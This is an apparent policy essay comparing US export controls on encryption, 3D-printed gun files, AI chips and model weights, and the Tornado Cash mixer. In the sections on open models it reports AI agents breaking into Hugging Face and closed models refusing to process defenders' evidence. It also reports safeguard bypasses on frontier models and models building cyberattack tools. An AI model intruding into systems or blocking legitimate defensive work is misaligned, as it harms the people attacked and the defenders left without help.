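The Clinton administration had already loosened the rules in January 2000. Companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad at any strength after a technical review, and anyone could publish source code on the internet after emailing the government the code's web address. The court cases probably contributed, but so did members of Congress who had sponsored bills to end the controls and software companies that were losing sales to foreign rivals. Commerce kept encryption as an exception to the rule that published material is exempt from export controls, which is why publishers had to send the email. In 2021 it dropped the email requirement for standard encryption methods.

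### The Liberator pistol

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for a plastic single-shot pistol, the Liberator, in May 2013. Anyone with a 3D printer could use them to make a working gun with no serial number. *Forbes* reported more than 100,000 downloads in two days.

On 8 May the State Department sent Defense Distributed a letter telling it to take down ten sets of files while officials decided whether the files needed a licence. The company complied, but file-sharing sites already had copies. The department took about two years to confirm that it considered the Liberator files controlled. Everytown (2020), which campaigns for gun control, credits the department with blocking anyone from publishing such files after the first takedown. Publication was legally barred, but other people went on sharing the files.

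The company sued in 2015. A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two to one to let it publish while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the company could still publish the files later if it won, but that files released now would stay online more or less forever, whatever the final judgment. The dissenting judge called the licence requirement an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

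The government was still defending its position on security grounds in April 2018, but in June it settled, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. The company put the files back online in late July. A group of states led by Washington sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2019 he struck down the permission to publish because the State Department had not adequately explained its change of position.

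In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action against Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing its gun files to the state's residents. The company took the files off its website but began mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to anyone in New Jersey without a gun manufacturer's licence. It is a second-degree crime, which usually means five to ten years in prison.

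Defense Distributed, which had once given its files to the whole world, resumed online distribution in 2020 on stricter terms. It now screens its visitors, sends files by encrypted transfer, and refuses people outside the United States and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence. Krause takes this description from the company's own complaint, so it doesn't show how well the screening works. The company was easier to prosecute than an anonymous uploader because it had an address, customers and officers who could go to prison.

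### The exception for gun files

In May 2018 the Trump administration proposed moving export control of most non-military firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Gun files would have moved too, and because Commerce's rules exclude published material, any file posted online would have been free of export control. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security at first thought its existing rules were adequate. It received nearly 3,000 comments, many from people alarmed about printed guns, and in the final rule of January 2020 it added an exception to the exclusion, section 734.7(c).

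Under the exception, a file remains controlled even after it is posted on the internet if it meets two conditions. It must be for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. It must also be in an electronic format ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

The transfer took effect for gun files more than a year late. States sued again, and in March 2020 another Seattle judge ordered the State Department to keep control of them. The Ninth Circuit overturned the order in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions about what belongs on its list. Commerce took over on 26 May, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021).

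The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021) show how strict the exception is. Anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence, and the Bureau's policy is to refuse, because a worldwide post also reaches embargoed countries. Posting without a licence can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The exception also covers a design file that isn't yet ready for a printer if software can convert it with little or no human help. It applies no matter how long a file has been online or how often people have downloaded it. Even if the Bureau licensed one person to post a file, anyone else would need a separate licence to repost it.

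A publisher can avoid the licence by limiting downloads to Americans and Canadians in their own countries, but it must verify who they are. A box that visitors tick to say they are American isn't enough. The rule requires the publisher to make access conditional, and Defense Distributed's screening works in much the same way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't try to restrict books and magazines about making guns, because it accepted that they were widely available. Federal export law also doesn't stop Americans from handing or mailing the same printer-ready files to one another within the United States. The Bureau chose to regulate posting online because the internet makes distribution easy and hard to trace. As with PGP, the government controls only the more convenient format, though a scanned book of printer instructions would presumably become a controlled file once someone posted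 it in a form ready for a machine.

### Whether working code is speech

Defense Distributed's lawyers argue that its files are information and do nothing by themselves. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, compares the files to blueprints. To turn one into a gun, a person has to add software, a machine, materials and judgment. If that is right, a rule against posting the files punishes people for what readers might do with information, and a licence requirement is worse because it lets officials suppress speech before anybody hears it.

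The government answers that a printer-ready file does more than express ideas. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, such files are "functional in nature" because they can cause a machine to turn raw material into a gun. People can still discuss and explain how a printed gun works. The Bureau says it limited the rule to machine-ready files partly because of free speech concerns.

In February 2026 a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously ruled against Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. Krause, writing for the court, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it doesn't cover code with no expressive purpose or use. She reasoned that robbing a bank isn't speech, even if it is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. She also rejected the comparison with music, because a written score can't carry out a non-expressive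 task on its own. Under the ruling, a court must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and how and why people use the code.

The court dismissed the case because the company had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those details. It did not decide that gun files fail this test, so the title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the ruling. A publisher could still win by showing that engineers study and discuss the files as designs. The ruling also concerned a state criminal law, not section 734.7(c).

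Blackman and Flores object that the Third Circuit considers function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech, and the government then has to justify restricting it. Under the new ruling, the publisher must first prove that the code is expressive, and if it can't, the government doesn't have to justify the restriction under the First Amendment. That difference could decide cases where there is little evidence.

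A 2001 ruling suggests that the government can restrict code even when a court treats it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech because programmers could learn from it, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. That seems the better approach for files that both explain a design and help to make the object, because the government must justify the restriction but can still restrict a dangerous function. The approach suits the Bureau's rule best where a file contains only machine instructions, and less well where it is a readable design that software can convert into those instructions.

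The Supreme Court has not said whether it will take the case. New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

### Printed guns and the copies that remain

Gun files are still easy to find, and the designs have improved. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon made from printed parts and ordinary hardware. He intended it for people in countries with strict gun laws, who could build it without buying regulated components. Rebels in Myanmar have since made and used it. American export law had little power over JStark because he was in Germany and released his work through online groups.

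American police are also finding more printed guns. About 20 departments recovered just over 30 in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to figures that gun-control campaigners collected. These numbers are small beside the 27,490 suspected home-made guns, many of them built from kits, that police recovered and reported for tracing in 2023. The rise shows that the controls didn't keep the files from people who wanted them. It doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because printers also became cheaper and better, and police can rarely tell from a recovered gun where its maker got the file.

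Export control had the most effect when it reached a publisher before release. Netscape needed the government's permission to sell its browser with strong encryption abroad, so for years it kept that version in the domestic market. The government acted against Zimmermann and Wilson after publication. The 2013 letter kept Defense Distributed's own copies offline for about five years, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times when it arrived. Blackman and Flores now cite millions of downloads, but that figure comes from the company and covers all its files over several periods.

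After a file was released, the government could still make it harder to find. Few well-known American companies will host a file if doing so could send their officers to prison, so a searcher has to try more obscure sites. This discourages people who are only curious, just as weak default encryption affected people who never changed their settings. It has less effect on someone willing to spend days printing and assembling a gun.

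Neither export regime had a way to remove copies people already held. The Bureau claims that a file remains under export control however many people have downloaded it, which lets prosecutors charge someone who posts it again. But an American who keeps a copy on a disk without sharing it hasn't exported anything.

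## US export control applied to AI chips, companies and models

The US government could threaten Philip Zimmermann and Cody Wilson because both lived in the United States. Most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, where an American licensing office has no authority. But they need thousands of specialised chips to train a large model, and nearly every factory able to make those chips relies on American machines or software. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has used that dependence to keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. In 2025 and 2026 it also tried to control AI models themselves.

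### How American law follows a chip made in Taiwan

US export control normally covers goods that leave the United States, American goods resold abroad, and foreign goods with more than a small share of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule can also cover foreign goods because of how a factory made them. For example, if a Chinese company designs a chip for training AI models and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the rule can bring the chip under American law even if it has no American parts and goes straight from Taiwan to China.

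The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if even one essential machine in the factory that makes it is. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites industry figures for 2024 in which the United States accounts for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. It would be very hard to run an advanced factory without the American share.

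The chip must also be powerful enough. Suppose it performs 500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Regulators multiply 500 by 8 to get its "total processing performance", 4,000, then divide that by the chip's area to get its performance density. If the area is 600 square millimetres, the density is about 6.7. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip belongs in the most tightly controlled class if its performance is at least 4,800, or if its performance is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The example chip meets the second test. Spreading the same circuits over 800 square millimetres would cut the density to 5 and move the chip into a lower class, but exporting it to China would still require a licence.

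The rule used to cover only chips bound for listed groups of countries, including China. Since January 2025 it has covered chips bound for any country, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). American law can now require a licence for any of these sales, though it doesn't always do so. It does require one if the buyer has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer takes delivery in another country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May.

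To prevent chip factories from claiming they didn't know what they were making, a companion rule presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the top class unless the designer has American approval or counts as "authorised". According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, an authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or another listed friendly place and have no Chinese parent. Since April 2026, it must also have applied for full approval within the previous 180 days. The Chinese company in the example can't qualify, so the factory needs an American licence to deliver its chip. For a chip this powerful, the factory would traditionally expect the licence to be refused.

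The Taiwanese factory has good reasons to comply, because it needs American spare parts and software, and the United States can fine it or cut off its access to them. Bosch, a German company, shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to Huawei, the Chinese technology group, between 2020 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated these as products of American technology that needed a licence, and Bosch had to settle. The sensors were a kind found in ordinary smartphones and cars, but the rule covered them because the buyer was Huawei.

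### The Entity List

Huawei was on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on it. The committee can list an organisation without proving a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe, from "specific and articulable facts" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), that the organisation is involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

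The licence requirement for a listed organisation usually covers everything under the Commerce Department's export rules, including ordinary items that other Chinese companies can buy freely. For some organisations, the committee adds a note that extends the requirement to certain foreign-made goods. In September 2025, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) attached such a note to Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which the bureau said was involved in making chips for AI and had supplied Russian military users.

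The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, but Americans may still download a listed company's models. The company may also download American research and open weights, because the controls exclude published material. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* contrasts the list with financial sanctions, which could stop Americans from dealing with a developer at all.

Officials have also been reluctant to use the list against the best-known AI developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. European governments hesitated over Taiwan and CFCs for a similar reason, since a trade restriction also has drawbacks for whoever imposes it.

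### What the listing cost Zhipu

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, is the best test of the Entity List because it was listed early and kept publishing models. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it and 10 other Chinese organisations on 16 January 2025. American officials alleged that Zhipu worked with China's military. Digital Policy Alert's *BIS adopts amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations* records that suppliers now need a licence to provide it with any controlled item, and that officials refuse applications by default.

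Six months later Zhipu released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion weights, and GLM-4.6 followed in September. GLM-5.2 came out on 13 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell it. That month it led the open-weight models on a widely used index. By October people could download GLM-5.3, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.4 appeared on 23 November.

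*Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as powered by Huawei chips. Running a finished model on such chips is easier than training one, so this is better evidence that Zhipu can serve customers without Nvidia chips than that it can train models without them.

The company's finances don't show much damage either. Its revenue rose from 45 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 191 million in the first half of 2025. About a year after the US added it to the Entity List, it sold shares in Hong Kong, seeking US$560 million at a valuation of US$6.6 billion, according to Qi's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. It planned to spend about 70% of the proceeds on research and development.

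eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that the export-control listing limited Zhipu's access to some American technologies and suppliers. But the chip rules already barred every Chinese company from buying the best processors without a licence, so the listing could only add to a restriction that Zhipu's rivals also faced. Moonshot AI, which was not listed, has had much the same shortage of computing power.

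There is no sign that the listing changed Zhipu's conduct, if that was the aim. The Bureau did not offer to take Zhipu off the list if it tested its models or kept dangerous ones closed, so Zhipu had nothing to gain by accepting a limit on releases. Taiwan's chemical exporters, by contrast, could keep their markets by following the rules. Zhipu's listing works more like a penalty, and a company that expects to stay on the list has a strong reason to switch to suppliers the United States doesn't control.

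### How much the chip limits have slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers were catching up until the middle of 2026 despite the controls, though the controls may have stopped them from drawing level. Outsiders can measure how far behind these developers are, but not how fast they would have moved with unlimited chips. AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking skills fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In late July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the general index, about three points below the strongest closed model. GLM-5.2 had previously led open models on that index with 51.

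Stronger signs of delay appeared in the autumn. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Zhipu missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a much larger model of roughly 3 trillion weights, and that new American limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the two companies.

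Such a delay would leave open models further behind closed ones. Suppose a new open model matches closed models released five months earlier. If the next open model arrives six months later, the gap will grow to 11 months just before its release. With a year between releases, it would reach 17 months. This calculation overstates the effect on the whole field, because other developers release models in between.

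Chinese companies have partly escaped the limits by using chips in other countries. A company can buy them through a foreign subsidiary or rent time on them over the internet. In May 2025 the administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule, which raised the question of whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau said such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, and the Bureau was reportedly investigating. By November, lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

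The government also opened a legal route: since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has been willing to license some advanced chips for China on conditions. The buyer must check its own customers and keep banned parties from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. For each chip, the rule also limits the amount sent to China to half of what American customers receive. Access is conditional, but the conditions concern who uses the chips, so a developer can meet all of them and still publish a dangerous model.

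A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies there are exempt.

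According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. Data centre operators in South-East Asia bear part of the cost and have begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the new rule, together with American companies' efforts to stop copying, as a serious threat to Chinese developers. The threat may be serious, but these developers have adapted before. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size. The chip limits probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years up to mid-2026, when they could rent chips. Their next two or three releases will be a better test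 of how serious the threat is.

### The control on closed weights

The January 2025 rule that widened the chip controls also created a licensing class, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 30,000 of them running at 40% efficiency would reach that total in a little over three months. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for trusted companies in low-risk countries.

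The Bureau's main worry was that a thief could copy a model's weights from a foreign data centre and immediately send them anywhere, so it wanted those data centres to meet security standards. It added no restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet.

Open weights did not need a licence. The Bureau called this its general practice, and it was consistent with the exclusion for published material, though the Bureau could have made an exception to that exclusion, as it had for gun files. As with other technical data, an American developer would have needed a licence to store its best weights on a server in Brazil, but not to post them publicly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that this also undermined the chip controls, because the United States was limiting China's ability to train advanced models while letting anyone publish them.

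The argument is logically sound, but it had less force in January 2025, when most American companies kept their strongest models closed for commercial reasons. It also assumes that the developer is American. The Bureau could have made it a crime for Meta to publish weights without a licence, but not for a Chinese company that trained its model in China.

No exporter had to comply with the control on model weights, so there is no record of how such a control would have worked. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, and that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Class 4E091 stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule, which deleted it but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

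### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

The administration had declined to enforce the control on closed weights, but it later went further against one American company. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

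Anthropic couldn't tell at short notice which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention any exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

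The directive had two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Bureau tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

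Mayer Brown says both uses were new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if that person doesn't receive the software. Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner.

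Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The government has since reversed the directive, and by late July ComplexDiscovery described Fable 5 as available through Anthropic's own interface. The reversal gives a court less reason to rule on the government's authority, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty. The November rule took a legally safer approach to remote access by regulating the chips in a data centre rather than the customer's use of them.

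### Why the order could not work on a downloaded model

The directive was a single letter to Anthropic, and it took effect at once because Anthropic controlled the computers that handled every request to Fable 5. Lawfare reports that the next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which it marketed on the promise of access without borders. Zhipu must have trained the model well before the directive, so the directive didn't cause the release. But the directive gave customers who had just lost a model a clear reason to want one that no government could withdraw.

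A comparable order against GLM-5.2 would have had no useful recipient, because Zhipu is outside American jurisdiction and can't recall the copies people already have. Making more copies is also quick. The files for Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and someone with a one-gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours.

The US government could order American hosting companies to stop serving a model and make it a crime for people under its jurisdiction to possess or use it. Both measures would mainly affect people who follow the law, and the police would have to find everyone else, as they would with files for 3D-printed guns.

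### Copying through model outputs

Chinese developers depend on American companies' models as well as their chips. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A few well-chosen answers can teach a skill that would otherwise take a lot of computing to develop. Companies commonly distill their own models, but leading developers of closed models object when a rival distills theirs in breach of the terms of service.

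The dispute escalated in July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable in a covert, industrial-scale operation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". A Moonshot executive, Huang Zhenxin, had denied such accusations the day before and credited the company's own design. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments entirely unfounded. Several researchers doubted that Fable 5 had been public long enough for distillation on that scale to shape K3.

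In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers. This makes the general charge more credible than it was in July, but it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

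*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the threatened penalties had not been imposed by mid-October. American companies acted instead. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a technique for drawing out a model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. Reuters was told that such defences contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. A closed developer can refuse service to a suspicious account without a new law, which makes its models' answers a kind of chokepoint. It also has a commercial reason to protect those answers, unlike most of the intermediaries that governments would like to enlist.

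These defences don't stop a developer from training a dangerous model honestly. They also weaken as open models improve, because a developer can distil an open model without an account.

### The case for restricting Chinese open models

"Restriction" could mean keeping Chinese models out of government offices, banning American companies from using them, or punishing their developers. The US government has done the most to restrict the models on its own computers. It has removed DeepSeek from federal systems, and Zhou counts procurement bans among the main American responses so far. A government has a clear right to choose its own software, and being overcautious does only modest harm.

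The case for a wider ban is stronger than it was a year ago. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model would be harder to find than that equipment, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Its behaviour may also differ in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. If American businesses come to depend on Chinese models, the suppliers could raise prices or change terms. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

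Misuse is another concern. The committees report that in September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. This suggests that Chinese models are catching up in hacking faster than the summer's tests indicated. A user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, and public reports say the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

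These arguments support different policies. The Huawei comparison gives hospitals and power companies good reason to know which models they run, and it may also justify a law that bars them from using some models. The South Korean attack is a weak argument for an American ban, because the attacker would have ignored it. To reduce that danger, a government would have to influence the developer before release or strengthen the banks' defenses. The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are in use.

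### The case that restriction drives users to foreign models

The strongest evidence on the other side is the June directive, which showed foreign customers that an American official could cut them off from a hosted model without notice. *Lawfare* notes that two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The city must have begun the project earlier, but an undecided foreign government would now have more reason to do the same. Each customer that leaves also reduces American leverage, since the United States can't attach conditions to a service the customer no longer buys.

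This argument applies to controls on American models, including any future limit on American open weights. Just Security has published a version of it, warning that export controls on open models would be porous and would weaken American influence. The argument applies less well to a ban on Chinese models inside the United States, because such a ban would push American users towards American suppliers. In July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, objected to a ban in a letter to President Trump, saying it would make small companies' work more expensive and entrench a few dominant providers.

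Two days later Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, shared an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and the hosting site Hugging Face. By the following Tuesday it had 77, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories argued that open weights increase competition and give defenders the same tools as attackers, and they wanted narrower legal remedies for unlawful distillation. Many had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Meta publishes weights.

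Defenders sometimes need an open model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack. Withdrawing open models would therefore harm security in some cases. Showing that defenders gain more than attackers would require counting the attacks that open models assist as well as the attacks they help contain.

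Anthropic and Amazon did not sign the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and regarded models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders. He instead proposed tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and faces cheaper open competitors.

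Amodei's proposal for testing has the same problem with outsiders. The United States can require tests of American developers and of anyone who wants to sell in the American market, but a Chinese developer that publishes weights for free may not need that market. Testing also helps only if the developer holds back a model that fails.

### Where export control can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The contrast between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 supports this argument. Of the supplies developers need before release, chipmaking machines look like the most promising chokepoint. Few countries make the best ones, their size makes them harder to smuggle than chips, and a factory needs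 years of spare parts and service from the manufacturer. Advanced chips are easier to move, and until November remote rental made them even easier to use.

Each successful control also encourages China to build substitutes, and Zhipu's use of Huawei chips is an early result. According to an article in Just Security, controls can buy time and preserve leverage over the most critical supplies, but can no longer decide who leads in AI once innovation spreads through open releases. Buying time may be enough if governments use it to repair vulnerable software or negotiate conditions for the next release. The United States doesn't yet offer Chinese developers more chips in return for testing their models and withholding the most dangerous ones.

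Chip limits do much less to restrict people who use a finished model. Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer, but a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory to hold it. In late November the going rate for a B300 was US$7.19 an hour, so renting eight would cost about $58 an hour. Governments can watch the suppliers that a developer needs for tens of thousands of chips over several months, but someone who needs one server for a weekend looks like any other customer.

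## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that nobody can withdraw

In August 2022, nearly four years before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. This was a harder target because the program runs on thousands of computers at once and even its authors could no longer change it. The sanctions lasted about 31 months, and because every use of the program leaves a public record, researchers could measure how much people reduced their use.

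### What Tornado Cash does

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of payments kept by a worldwide network of computers. Its currency is ether (ETH). Anyone can look up an address and see everything it has sent and received. Addresses don't carry names, but once somebody links one to a person, anyone can see that person's payment history.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides the link between payer and recipient. A user sends a fixed sum, say 100 ETH, to a pool that holds other people's deposits of 100 ETH, and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves to the program that they know a valid code, without revealing which one, and the pool pays 100 ETH to a new address. The protection depends on how many people have deposited. If the pool had only one depositor, an observer would know whose money came out. With 1,000 depositors, the observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly,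 unless users give themselves away, for example by withdrawing at once.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on Ethereum that make payments automatically. The developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded them in 2019 and could at first update them. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter or remove the pools, as federal appeals judge Don Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The developers kept control of some optional parts and of a website that made the pools easy to use.

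### Why the Treasury acted

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the sum laundered through the mixer since 2019 at more than $7 billion. That included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group backed by North Korea. This theft and the two others named in the announcement total about $559 million. Blockchain analysts had counted close to $7 billion passing through the mixer for all purposes, so the Treasury's figure overstates the amount laundered.

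The US Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons, which barred Americans from dealing with it. *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first such listing of a software protocol rather than an organisation.

According to the announcement, sanctions aim "to bring about a positive change in behavior", but no penalty could make anyone change the pools. The founders could still change the website, where they had added a check for sanctioned addresses. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) later accused them of knowing that the check was easy to evade.

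### How the intermediaries responded

GitHub, where the developers published their code, removed it on the day of the announcement and suspended their accounts. In September 2022 the Treasury clarified that Americans could still copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form. Other people had already republished it by then.

Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at the listed addresses. It could do this because it can stop any address from moving USDC, a power nobody has over ether.

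The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses. Major wallets, the programs people use to hold and send cryptocurrency, blocked the site or displayed warnings (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, 2025). People with some technical skill could still use the pools by typing commands. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ETH, then worth some $63 million (*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, 2022).

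### How far use fell

Brownworth, Durfee and other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and elsewhere wrote the most careful study of the sanctions, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024). They collected every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared the weeks before and after the sanctions were announced. Average weekly deposits fell 74%, from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals fell 69%, from 1,093 to 341. The number of addresses making their first deposit fell from about 297 a week to 70.

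The study does not compare Tornado Cash with an unsanctioned mixer, and cryptocurrency markets were weak in 2022. But the fall was abrupt and coincided with the sanctions announcement. The project's own token had been rising until the day before, which suggests that nobody expected the sanctions, and then lost 60% of its value in a few days.

Cristodaro and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, extended the count to June 2025 and to two other blockchains, and reported that deposits fell by more than 90% on all three. Their figure for Ethereum looks too high because it starts from an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. That would make over 500,000 deposits by August 2022, but their table counts only about 202,000 for the whole period to 2025. A fall of roughly three-quarters is better supported.

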